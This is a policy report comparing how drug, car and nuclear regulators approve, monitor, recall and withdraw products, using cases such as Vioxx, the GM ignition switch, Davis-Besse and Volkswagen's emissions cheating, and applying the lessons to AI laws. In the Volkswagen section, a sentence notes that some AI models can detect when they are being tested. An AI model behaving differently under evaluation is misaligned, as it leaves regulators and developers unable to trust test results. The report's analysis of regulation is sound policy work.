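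Under a version of section 50.59, the developer would need a safety report on the original model, setting out its functions, the accidents the developer had considered and the tests it had used. The tool would affect how the model performs its functions, so the developer could not stop at the screening stage. If the report dealt only with harmful text, deleting a customer's files would be a different type of accident, and the developer would need permission even if it thought such an accident very unlikely. If the report already covered similar tools, the developer would have to know whether the new one increased the likelihood or severity of accidents more than minimally, and whether tests of written answers could measure what the model did with a tool. As at San Onofre, the regulator might never see the update if the developer's tests were wrong.

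A system modelled on drug supplements would first need to define what the regulator had approved. If it had approved only the weights, a new tool would fall outside the approval. If it had approved the model for particular uses with particular tools, the developer would have to report a new tool, and the waiting period would depend on what the tool could do. For example, the regulator might let a developer add a search tool after 30 days but require approval before the model could run programs or spend money. A filter that blocked a larger share of dangerous requests could take effect at once. Someone would have to update these rules as developers invented new tools.

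To use an advance plan, the developer would have to describe the tool before the regulator approved the original model. The plan would also have to limit the tool's use and specify how the combined system would be tested and what results it had to achieve. A developer that expected to add the tool within six months could prepare such a plan, but one that thought of the tool only after approval would need another route.

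Under self-certification, the developer would have to check whether any published standard covered tool use and, if so, whether the updated model met it. If the standard limited how often a model could take forbidden actions in a specified test, the developer could run the test and, if the model passed, release the update the same day. If no standard applied, the developer could release the update without testing it, and a regulator would need evidence of a defect to stop the release.

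All these methods put the duty on the company that holds the approval or issues the certificate. Nobody outside Edison could have fitted new steam generators at San Onofre. But a business customer can often connect an AI model to a new tool with a few lines of code, and the developer may not know about it.

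## Reports, recalls, inspectors and withdrawals after approval

A product can turn out to be dangerous even if nobody has changed it. Drug trials are too small and too short to reveal some side effects. A car's certificate covers only what the published standards cover, and a reactor's licence relies on calculations about accidents that nobody has staged at full scale. The FDA, NHTSA and the NRC each monitor products in use for the dangers their own entry requirements are likely to miss.

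### What a trial of 3,000 people can't rule out

Suppose a company gives a new drug to 3,000 people and none of them suffers liver failure. If each patient's true risk is *π*, the probability of seeing no cases is (1 − *π*)³⁰⁰⁰. To find the highest plausible risk, *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* sets this probability at 5 per cent and solves for *π*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/3000), or about 1 in 1,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so in any large trial the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of patients. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If a million people then take the drug, about 1,000 of them could suffer liver failure without contradicting the trial.

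The rule gives an upper limit, and the true risk may be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators want companies to use the rule to estimate the frequency of a side effect first seen after approval. This can make the side effect look more common than it is. The limit can also be too low for people unlike those in the trial, such as patients with several other illnesses.

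A larger trial does little to reveal harm that takes years to appear. Merck began selling the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and withdrew it in 2004, after a long trial found about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking it as among those on a placebo. The difference became clear only after about 18 months of treatment. Heart attacks are also common, so a doctor whose patient had one while taking Vioxx had little reason to blame the drug.

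### How the FDA follows a drug after approval

The FDA's main source of warnings is its database of adverse event reports. Companies must report what they learn, but most doctors and patients can choose whether to report. Analysts look for reactions that appear unusually often with one drug. If liver failure accounts for 2 per cent of reports on a new drug but only 0.2 per cent of those on all others, they have a reason to investigate. But they can't calculate the risk from the reports, because they don't know how many cases went unreported or how many people took the drug. The FDA therefore also searches insurance claims and medical records, which include patients who took the drug and stayed well.

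When these sources can't answer a question, the FDA can require the company to run another study. The agency usually still has questions when it approves a drug. According to *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics*, 97 of 110 new drugs it approved from 2009 to 2012 came with at least one required study.

Companies are slow to finish these studies. Moore and Furberg (2014), in *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks*, followed the drugs approved in 2008 and found that by 2013 companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 study commitments, or 31 per cent. According to the FDA's *Report on the Performance of Drugs and Biologics Firms*, by 30 September 2024 companies had fulfilled 113 of the 280 study requirements the agency set in the 2019 fiscal year, or 40 per cent. The FDA had released them from another 55, which it does when a study is no longer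 feasible or useful, or when the company has withdrawn the application. The two percentages are only roughly comparable because the newer one includes studies of older drugs.

The FDA describes 70 per cent of its 1,636 open requirements as on schedule, but more than half of those were studies that companies had not started and did not yet have to start. Companies also failed to file 101 of the 750 progress reports due that year.

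The FDA has little power to speed up some of the studies it requires after approval. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, examined 137 studies in children that the agency required when it approved new drugs between 2015 and 2019. Companies fell behind on 65 of them. The FDA can send a noncompliance letter only after a company misses the final deadline, and it sent letters about nine studies. Seven of the nine remained unfinished, typically about four years after the letter. The law lets the FDA fine companies for late studies in adults but not in children.

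### Restricting or withdrawing a drug

The FDA can also make a company control how people use a dangerous drug. A risk evaluation and mitigation strategy may require doctors to train, pharmacies to register or patients to take tests. A woman who could become pregnant, for example, needs a negative pregnancy test before she can receive thalidomide. These programmes can also harm patients by keeping them from a useful drug. Pharmacists used to need a recent blood count before dispensing clozapine, a schizophrenia drug that can destroy white blood cells. The FDA ended that programme in 2025, partly because it made the drug harder to get, but kept the warnings.

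Withdrawing approval is slower because the company has a right to a hearing. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births. Results from a confirmatory trial showed in 2019 that the drug did not work, and the FDA proposed withdrawal in 2020. The manufacturer contested the proposal, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, in 1977. Most companies withdraw a dangerous drug themselves when the FDA presses them.

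Downing, Shah, Aminawung and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, followed the 222 novel drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 for a median of nearly 12 years to measure how often new dangers came to light. They counted safety withdrawals, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety announcements. Seventy-one of the drugs, or 32 per cent, had at least one such event, and the first came a median of 4.2 years after approval. Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so the FDA mostly responded by telling doctors more about the drug.

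The 32 per cent includes only drugs whose dangers were found. A drug without a new warning may be safe, or nobody may have looked hard enough. Downing and colleagues found about twice the rate of events among drugs with accelerated approval, and nearly twice the rate among those approved close to the FDA's deadline. Yet drugs reviewed in under 200 days had fewer events than the rest, perhaps because the easiest applications go through fastest.

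Cancer drugs with accelerated approval also need follow-up. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* found that 36 of the 52 approved from 2011 to 2020 (69 per cent) later had a safety action. This share is much higher than Downing and colleagues' 32 per cent mainly because it includes ordinary label additions, which they did not count. Two of the drugs left the market for safety reasons.

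### How NHTSA looks for defects

NHTSA needs reports of dangers that no vehicle standard covers. Tens of thousands of owners file complaints each year. Congress also required early warning reports in 2000, after failures of Firestone tyres, many on Ford Explorers, had killed more than 200 people. Large manufacturers send these reports every quarter, listing claims about deaths and injuries along with counts of complaints and warranty repairs, sorted by part.

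Automated driving needed a separate reporting system because an ordinary crash report may include nothing about the software. In 2021 NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or advanced driver assistance. It initially required reports of the most serious crashes within one day. In June 2025 it extended that deadline to five days and stopped requiring reports of some less serious crashes involving driver assistance.

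If NHTSA's screeners see a possible pattern, investigators open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for its records. They may then move to an engineering analysis, in which they test parts and compare failure rates with those of similar cars. If they conclude that the car has a safety defect, which legally depends on whether the risk is unreasonable, they ask for a recall. Manufacturers nearly always agree before the agency has to order one. Manufacturers also start most recalls themselves, since they must report a safety defect as promptly as a violation of a standard.

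### The General Motors ignition switch

In 2002 a General Motors engineer, Ray DeGiorgio, approved an ignition switch that turned more easily than the company's specification allowed. GM used it in the Saturn Ion, the Chevrolet Cobalt and several other small cars. A bump in the road or a heavy key ring could turn the key out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power assistance for the steering and brakes, and the airbags lost the power to inflate.

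No federal standard covered how hard an ignition key should be to turn. The cars could also pass a crash test, because engineers run the test with the ignition on and the key might well stay in that position. Self-certification therefore gave GM no particular reason to examine the connection between the switch and the airbags.

GM learned of the stalling both before it began selling the Cobalt in 2004 and soon after. In 2005 its engineers considered a better switch that would have added less than a dollar to the cost of each car, but the company rejected it as too expensive. Managers treated stalling as an inconvenience to customers. In December 2005 GM sent dealers a bulletin suggesting that owners remove heavy items from their key rings. By then Amber Rose, a Maryland teenager, had died in a Cobalt whose airbag did not inflate.

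DeGiorgio approved a stronger switch in 2006 without changing the part number. GM engineers who later investigated the crashes could not understand why the airbags failed in older Cobalts but not in newer ones, because the records showed the same switch in both.

Others came close to the answer. A Wisconsin state trooper investigating a 2006 crash that killed two teenagers noticed that the key was out of position, and in his 2007 report he linked this to the airbags not deploying. The same year, a NHTSA official proposed an investigation after finding four fatal Cobalt and Ion crashes in which the airbags had not deployed, but an agency panel decided that the cars did not stand out enough from others. NHTSA looked again in 2010 and still did not open an investigation.

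A lawsuit exposed the change. Brooke Melton died in a Cobalt in Georgia in 2010, and her parents' lawyer hired an engineer who took apart an old switch and a new one and found that they differed. The lawyer confronted DeGiorgio with this in April 2013. GM began its recall in February 2014 and soon extended it to about 2.6 million cars. That year it paid a $35 million civil penalty, the highest NHTSA could impose at the time, for reporting the defect late. In 2015 it paid $900 million to settle a federal criminal case. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

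The case shows a weakness in relying on reports. GM had the engineering records, NHTSA had the complaints and the trooper had explained the mechanism, but for years nobody with the power to order a recall put this information together. Premarket approval of the whole car might also have missed the faulty switch, unless a reviewer had asked what happened to the airbags when the key moved.

### Getting recalled cars repaired

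A recall works only if owners bring in their cars. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) measures the share of recalled vehicles repaired by the fifth quarterly report after a remedy becomes available. For recalls by the major manufacturers from 2018 to 2022, the rate was 62.1 per cent, little higher than the 60 per cent NHTSA reported for 2014 to 2018. At 62.1 per cent, a recall of a million cars would leave about 380,000 unrepaired at that point.

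Recall repair rates depend most on the age of the car. NHTSA found that owners had 84.1 per cent of the cars repaired when the oldest car in the recall was no more than three years old, but only 34.2 per cent when it was ten or older. Old cars change hands more often and seldom go back to a dealer. Delays also lower the rate, from about 67 per cent when the remedy was ready within 60 days to about 45 per cent when it took over a year. The agency takes the manufacturers' repair counts largely on trust. Car rental companies must repair their recalled cars before renting them out, but no federal law requires private owners to repair theirs.

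Robotaxis avoid most of this problem because one company usually controls the whole fleet. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, after a video showed one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The school district in Austin, Texas, had recorded about twenty similar violations. In December Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had already received new software. But Austin's schools had reported further violations after Waymo told them of earlier software changes. A second federal agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, began investigating in January 2026. A company that controls its fleet can repair every car within days, but the repair may not work. An AI developer has similar control over a model that it keeps on its own servers.

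### Inspectors inside the plant

Regulators have almost no statistics on reactor accidents. Engineers have tested emergency cooling on smaller reactors and on electrically heated models, but nobody has tested it by deliberately breaking a main pipe in a full-size power plant. The NRC therefore looks for signs that a plant no longer matches the assumptions behind its licence.

Most US nuclear plants have at least two resident inspectors, who work for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but have offices on site. They can enter nearly any part of the plant without notice, watch the operators, read the logs and check whether safety equipment works, though they see only a sample of the plant's activities. The NRC moves them after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff they inspect.

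The utility must also report problems itself. It must notify the NRC within an hour of declaring an emergency, and within four or eight hours of many less serious events, such as an automatic shutdown. It must then send a written report within 60 days.

Since 2000 the NRC has combined inspection findings with measures such as the number of unplanned shutdowns in its Reactor Oversight Process. It grades a finding partly by how much the problem raised the chance of core damage:

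| Grade | Increase in yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 1 in a million |
| White | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| Yellow | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Red | More than 1 in 10,000 |

Suppose a backup pump is broken for 36 days, about a tenth of a year. If the outage raises the annual risk of core damage by 1 in 20,000 while it lasts, the increase for the whole year is a tenth of that, 1 in 200,000, and the finding is white. More serious findings bring more inspections and eventually an order to shut down. The NRC can make such an order effective immediately. In 1987 it closed the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty.

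### The hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse

In early 2001 inspectors in South Carolina found cracks in the metal tubes, called nozzles, that carry control rods through a reactor's lid. A nozzle that broke off would leave a hole in the reactor. That August the NRC asked similar plants to show that they were safe, and it wanted the most vulnerable ones to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy, which ran the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait until the plant shut down to refuel at the end of March 2002.

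NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant but did not issue it. Instead, the agency and FirstEnergy agreed on a shutdown date of 16 February. In early March, workers repairing a cracked nozzle found a cavity about the size of a football beside it. Boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the lid's roughly 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a centimetre thick, which was not designed for the task, held in water at about 150 times atmospheric pressure. The NRC later estimated that the lining could have burst within 2 to 13 months of further operation.

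Davis-Besse had pumps to replace water lost through a hole, but the utility later found that debris might have blocked the pumps' water supply. It is therefore uncertain how close the plant came to a meltdown.

Workers had photographed rust-red deposits on the lid in 2000, and they had to keep changing filters clogged with rust and boric acid. Yet the NRC's performance indicators for the plant were green. The resident inspectors had seen some of the warning signs without realizing what they meant, and FirstEnergy had given the agency false information about its past inspections of the lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded in 2002 that the agency had let the plant run until February largely to limit FirstEnergy's costs. The NRC's chairman disputed this.

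The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million, and the company paid another $28 million to avoid prosecution. Davis-Besse stayed closed for two years. In 2001 the NRC had the legal power to shut the plant, and it had people on the site every working day. But it lacked proof of immediate danger, and it could have obtained that proof only by shutting the plant and looking under the deposits.

### Making an old plant meet a new requirement

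New knowledge may show that a nuclear plant needs better equipment even though it still complies with its licence. The backfit rule governs the changes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order at a licensed plant, including changes to procedures and organization as well as equipment. It also applies when the NRC reinterprets an old requirement.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can order a change to a nuclear plant regardless of cost if adequate protection requires it or the plant violates an existing requirement. For any other improvement, the NRC has to show in a written analysis that the benefit is substantial and worth the cost.

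The commissioners used both parts of the rule after the 2011 accident at Fukushima. In March 2012 they treated reliable vents as necessary for adequate protection at American reactors with containment buildings like Fukushima's, and ordered utilities to install them. NRC staff also recommended filters to trap radioactive material passing through the vents. The staff's cost calculations alone did not justify the filters, so their recommendation relied partly on benefits they could not price, such as protection against uncertainty. The commissioners declined to order filters in 2013 and dropped the idea in 2015.

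### What each backstop needs in order to work

The three agencies have to find the product, recognize the harm, hear about it and stop people from using the product. They differ in which of these they find difficult:

| | Drugs | Cars | Reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the product | Makers can trace packages but seldom know the patients | Each car has an identification number, though owners change | The NRC knows every site |
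| Recognizing the harm | Hard if the illness is common or slow to appear | Crashes are obvious, their causes often are not | Inspectors must notice damage before an accident |
| Hearing about it | The company must report; most doctors need not | The manufacturer must report; owners need not | The utility must report, and NRC staff work on site |
| Stopping use | Withdrawal, usually after a hearing | Recall, but private owners can ignore it | Immediate shutdown order |

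People outside government fill some of these gaps. Carpenter and Ezell point out that health insurers help to enforce drug law because they generally pay only for listed products from recognized providers. The FDA can also rely on doctors to stop prescribing a drug once they read a new warning. NHTSA has no similar group to keep owners from using defective cars, which helps to explain why so many recalled cars stay on the road. Only the NRC permanently stations its own employees at the plants it regulates. This is practical because it oversees so few of them.

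All three agencies have recently lost staff. The health department announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 3,500 full-time jobs at the FDA, while promising to spare reviewers and inspectors. In June 2025, Reuters reported that NHTSA was losing more than a quarter of its employees. The NRC has also been losing experienced people. Companies must still file reports, but the agencies have fewer people to read them and notice when several small problems have the same cause.

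## What each regime costs and what it misses

A safety regime can let a harmful product through, as the FDA did with Vioxx, or it can block or delay a good one. Carpenter and Ting (2007), in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas*, call the first a Type I error and the second a Type II error. Their example of a Type II error is the late arrival in America of beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs. William Wardell, a critic of the FDA, estimated in the 1970s that the delay to one of them had caused over 10,000 deaths a year. Carpenter and Ting find his claim plausible, but they note that he used no rigorous statistical method and that they know of no replication.

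### When a gate is worth its cost

A simple rule shows what the choice depends on. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, and each quantity is an average for one class of product. A gate pays when:

*p* · *s* · *H* > (1 − *p*)(*B* · *D* + *f* · *V*) + *C*

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| *p* | Share of products that are harmful | 0.05 |
| *s* | Share of harmful products that the test catches | 0.6 |
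| *H* | Harm a product does before a recall works | 1,000 |
| *B* | Monthly benefit of a good product | 1 |
| *D* | Months of delay | 10 |
| *f* | Share of good products refused | 0.05 |
| *V* | Value of a good product, counted from the end of the delay | 100 |
| *C* | Cost of testing one product | 5 |

*H*, *B*, *V* and *C* are all in the same unit, say millions of dollars. The gate prevents 0.05 × 0.6 × 1,000 = 30 in harm per product and costs 0.95 × (1 × 10 + 0.05 × 100) + 5 = 19.25, so it prevents more harm than it costs. If a faster recall cuts *H* to 500, the harm prevented falls to 15, which is less than the cost. The gate breaks even when *H* is about 642.

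A regulator that can recall products quickly has less need for premarket approval. But many small accidents can add up to great harm if nobody finds their common cause, as happened with General Motors' faulty ignition switch.

The quality of the test also matters. With *H* at 1,000, the gate's costs exceed its benefits if the test catches fewer than 38.5 per cent of harmful products. The same is true if the regulator refuses 20 per cent of good products instead of 5 per cent, which raises the cost to 33.5. Delay matters less in this example, since it could last about 21 months before the costs exceeded the benefits.

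The rule is least helpful for rare disasters. Suppose one product in 1,000 is harmful but does 100,000 units of damage. The gate prevents 60 units of harm per product at a cost of about 20. If one product in 10,000 is harmful, the gate prevents only 6. A regulator could not determine which rate is right from a few dozen products, so it would have to guess whether the gate is worth its cost.

### How firms respond

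The rule treats the share of harmful products as fixed, but firms may take more care if they expect a review or a lawsuit. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compares safety regulation with the threat of paying damages. He argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and how much each system costs to run.

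Suppose a company with $1 billion in assets runs a plant that has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $50 million safety system would remove the risk, and it is worth buying for society because it prevents an expected $100 million of harm. But the company can't lose more than its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is only $10 million and it has no financial reason to buy the system. A regulator could require it, but one that couldn't tell dangerous plants from safe ones might impose the same cost on both.

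Shavell's formal version, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), assumes that the regulator has imperfect information and that firms may escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. Under these assumptions, neither liability nor regulation is always better, and using both is generally best. In the example above, if fear of lawsuits halved the share of harmful products to 0.025, a gate would prevent 15 units of harm at a cost of about 19.6, so it would no longer be worthwhile. Fear of lawsuits has the least effect on firms that could cause more harm than they could pay for, and *H* is often large enough to justify a gate for those firms.

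Carpenter and Ting model how an approval requirement affects which products firms submit. The firm in their model knows more about its product than the regulator does, although neither is certain of its quality. The firm can run up to two experiments, whose results the regulator also sees, before it submits the product or gives up. The regulator has a higher standard than the firm and can only accept or reject. In this model, the requirement deters firms from submitting the worst products, so the number of rejections understates how many bad products it keeps off the market. But the regulator often can't distinguish a product that just meets its standard from one that falls just short.

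The model also predicts that large firms, which can test more cheaply, will get more bad products approved after short development, and small firms after long development. Carpenter and Ting tested this on 196 drugs approved from 1976 to 1985, measuring error by the length of serious additions to each drug's label. For a later sample of 1,071 drugs, they also used withdrawals in other countries. The results broadly fit the predictions, but one of them rests on only 18 drugs, and a new warning doesn't prove that approving the drug was a mistake. They did not test Type II errors, which are rejections of good drugs. Most drugs approved abroad eventually win approval in the United States, and nobody can know which drugs regulators everywhere wrongly rejected.

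*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2022) adds what people learn after a product goes on sale. In its model, a product is either good or bad for society, and the firm and the regulator start equally unsure which. The firm pays for tests before release, everyone sees the results, and more evidence arrives while the product is in use. The firm earns the same from a bad product as from a good one, so without regulation it would release every product immediately and never withdraw one.

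The best response depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. If none of it does, making the firm pay for all the harm from a bad product gives it the right incentives. If others gain a great deal, as they do from a vaccine in a pandemic, the firm has too little reason to pay for tests. The regulator should then lift liability and accept somewhat weaker evidence than it would if it controlled the testing. If others gain only a little, the regulator can keep its ideal standards and use liability to discourage excessive testing.

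Henry and colleagues assume that the firm can't hide its results and, in the main version, that harm builds up gradually. The model therefore fits a drug with a slow side effect better than a product that might cause one disaster before anyone could withdraw it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, consider activities that are costly to undo and whose harm becomes clear only after they begin. They work out when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision. For example, a company might refuse to build a reactor if the NRC could easily reconsider its approval once the money was spent.

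### Did the 1962 drug law keep out good drugs?

An average of 41.5 new chemical entities (single-ingredient drugs not previously sold in the United States) entered the US market each year from 1951 to 1962. The average fell to 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Peltzman (1973) asked how much of this fall the 1962 drug amendments had caused and whether patients had benefited from them.

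Sam Peltzman fitted an equation to data from 1948 to 1962 that predicted the number of new drugs from prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of existing drugs. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year after 1962. Fewer appeared, and he attributed the whole shortfall to the 1962 US drug amendments. He estimated the effect on consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers would have paid for a drug and what they did pay. By this measure, patients lost much more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. The net loss was equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on drug purchases.

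Peltzman also looked for signs that the law had improved the average new drug. Using evaluations by the American Medical Association, he classed 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative. For 1964–70 the share was half that, at 9 of 94. He accepted that this was suggestive, but estimated that buyers had wasted too little money on such drugs to change his conclusion. Other comparisons, such as the drugs covered by state welfare programmes, showed no improvement. He argued that an arbitrary limit on the number of new drugs would have had much the same effect as the law.

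The study measures the cost of approval better than its benefit. It leaves out the law's effects on drug safety, so the 5 to 10 per cent figure would not include the benefit of preventing another thalidomide. It also infers a drug's value largely from demand, although doctors choose drugs and patients or insurers pay for them. An article from the 1970s in the Cato Institute's archive argues that doctors generally learn little from experience without large controlled experiments, in which case an ineffective drug could sell well for years.

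Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas (1978), in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, criticized Peltzman for blaming the law for everything his equation didn't predict. Researchers might have already made the easiest discoveries, firms and doctors might have become more cautious after thalidomide, and better science might have led firms to run costlier safety tests anyway. To separate the law's effect from these other causes, they compared the United States with Britain, which did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. The number of new drugs per unit of research spending fell in both countries, but more in the United States. They concluded that the American law had roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

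Britain was an imperfect comparison, because it began safety reviews in 1963 and its companies also developed drugs for American patients. Both facts would tend to make the American law's effect look smaller than it was. The comparison therefore supports Peltzman's claim that the law reduced innovation, but not his claim that it caused the whole decline.

*Peltzman Revisited* (2022) examines two later changes. When the government made it easier to sell generic drugs in 2017, more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. The paper estimates that consumers gained more from this than they lost from reduced innovation. It also finds that accelerated approval of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020 brought unprecedented net benefits. The vaccines still went through large randomized trials, so this finding supports shortening the approval delay rather than removing the approval requirement.

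### Approvals just before a deadline

Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, tested whether deadlines lead reviewers to miss dangers. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before its deadline with drugs it approved at other times. For the drugs approved near the deadline, the odds of a later safety withdrawal were about 5.5 times as high, and the odds of a new boxed warning were about 4.4 times as high.

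Safety withdrawals are rare, so the estimate for them is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.3 to 27.8. FDA staff disputed some of the data and found no statistically significant link in their own analysis. The authors corrected errors but kept their conclusion. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and cause more problems later, whether or not officials rush. Downing and colleagues found a similar but weaker pattern in more recent drugs.

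### Recalls of medical devices

*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA considered the most serious. Eighty (71 per cent) involved devices the FDA had cleared under 510(k), the route based on similarity to an existing device, and 21 (19 per cent) involved devices with full premarket approval. The FDA clears far more devices than it approves, so these counts alone don't show that full approval is safer.

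The Government Accountability Office reported about 12,000 clearances and 170 original approvals in the fiscal years 2003 to 2007. Dividing the number of serious recalls by these totals gives about 0.7 per 100 cleared devices and 12 per 100 approved ones. The calculation is rough because the recalls cover different years and many recalled devices were older. But Dubin and colleagues (2021) also found a higher rate among approved devices. Of the devices that entered the market from 2008 to 2017, manufacturers recalled about 27 per cent of the approved ones and 11 per cent of the cleared ones.

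That doesn't show that full approval makes devices worse, because a small fault in a heart valve, which needs full approval, is more likely to lead to a serious recall than a small fault in a wheelchair. To isolate the effect of the review, researchers would need to compare equally risky devices that entered the market by different routes.

### Lives saved by vehicle standards

*Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Charles Kahane, NHTSA, 2015) estimated that seat belts, airbags, better brakes and other equipment saved 613,501 lives in the United States from 1960 to 2012. Kahane first estimated how much each technology reduced the risk of death, mostly by comparing crashes of vehicles with and without it. He then used crash records to calculate how many more people would have died if vehicles had had none of these technologies. Seat belts accounted for more than half the lives saved.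 A later NHTSA study put the number of deaths prevented from 1968 to 2019 at over 860,000.

The equipment was fairly cheap. NHTSA estimated that its standards had added about $839, in 2002 dollars, to the cost of an average new car by 2001.

These studies give good evidence that the equipment works, but they don't show how many lives the standards saved. Kahane included equipment that manufacturers installed before any standard required it, and some of it would have spread without regulation. Seat belts also save only the people who wear them, and state laws did much to increase belt use. In 1975 Peltzman argued that drivers of safer cars took enough extra risks to cancel out the benefit. Later research has generally found a smaller offset.

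Kahane's total counts deaths that known technologies prevented, so it also doesn't measure what self-certification misses. The ignition-switch deaths, for example, came from a fault that no standard covered.

### How much licensing adds to the cost of reactors

*Power Plant Cost Escalation* (Komanoff, 1981) found that American reactors cost 142 per cent more per unit of capacity in 1978 than in 1971, after inflation. Costs rose along with the number of reactors built or under construction, and Komanoff argued that regulators demanded more as the industry grew and they discovered more problems. But project size, labour problems and construction experience also changed over those years, so the pattern doesn't show how much of the increase regulation caused.

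*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) breaks down the cost of building nuclear plants into its parts. Most of the increase from 1976 to 1987 came from indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision. Safety rules explained only part of the later increase in the cost of containment buildings, and falling labour productivity was also important. Even this breakdown can't settle how much of the increase regulation caused, because when workers wait a week for engineers to redesign a pipe support, the cause may be a new NRC requirement or a mistake by the builder.

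Construction costs have varied widely among countries that license reactors. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, found that costs in South Korea fell over several decades, even though reactors there also need government permits. If the figures are right, licensing does not have to make each generation of reactors more expensive. Critics objected that nobody had independently audited the Korean figures and that the study left out interest during construction. That omission matters because delays increase interest costs, as they did at Vogtle.

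None of these studies counts the accidents that licensing prevented, or the people who died from air pollution because a coal plant kept running in place of a reactor that was late or never built.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test because the test differs so much from ordinary driving. In the laboratory, a car runs on rollers while a technician follows a fixed pattern of speeds. The software recognized these conditions by monitoring speed, running time, air pressure and steering, and then turned the emission controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. Volkswagen sold about 11 million of these cars worldwide, including nearly 600,000 in the United States.

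Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose the problem by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. In 2014 they reported that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and began a recall that December. The new software reduced emissions somewhat, but it also used the angle of the steering wheel to detect tests more reliably. California officials tested repaired cars in 2015 and found that they still polluted too much.

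Volkswagen needed new certificates before it could sell its 2016 models, and officials refused to issue them without an explanation. The company admitted the cheating on 3 September 2015. It later pleaded guilty to federal crimes and agreed to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated that the excess pollution from about 482,000 of the cars sold in the United States would cause roughly 59 early deaths.

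The laboratory test measured emissions accurately, but it missed almost all of the harm because Volkswagen's cars behaved differently on the road. Self-certification based on the same test would have had the same weakness. Some AI models can also detect when they are being tested, though tests during ordinary use are harder to detect. Requiring a new certificate for each model year also proved valuable, because it gave officials leverage over Volkswagen after their original test had failed.

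### Why the evidence doesn't rank the regimes

These studies mostly compare cases within a regime rather than between regimes. Peltzman compared a strict approval law with a weaker one, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared decisions by the same agency at different times. Kahane compared cars with and without particular equipment, which doesn't measure the effect of self-certification, because a seat belt would save the same number of lives if an official had approved the car.

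The studies also measure different outcomes, so nobody can directly compare 25 missing drugs a year with a recall rate or the construction cost of a reactor. Converting them into money would require an estimate of the disasters each regime had prevented, which is especially uncertain for reactors because serious accidents are rare.

A fair comparison of the regimes would apply them to the same product. Cars come closest, since European authorities approve each type and American manufacturers certify their own cars. But the safety standards, roads, speeds and drivers also differ, so a lower death rate in Europe would not show that type approval works better.

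Governments tend to put the most dangerous products under the strictest regimes, so a strict regime can have a worse safety record than a lenient one even if it prevents more harm. For example, fully approved medical devices can have more recalls than cleared ones.

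## What AI laws and bills ask for, sorted by regime

As of early December 2026, no law in the United States or the European Union requires a developer to get an official's approval before releasing a frontier model. The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU come closest to self-certification. Congress has not passed any of the AI safety bills before it, two of which would create a gate before release.

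| Measure | Status | Who produces the evidence | Who decides on release | If officials do nothing | After a major change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Developer | Developer | Developer may release | New public report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Law from January 2027 | Developer | Developer | Developer may release | New public report |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Law | Developer | Developer | Developer may release | Updated risk assessment |
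| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Developer, plus a licensed verifier for the largest | Developer | Developer may release | New public report |
| S. 2938 | Bill | Developer and Energy Department | Developer, after joining a testing programme | Developer may release once it has joined | No separate rule |
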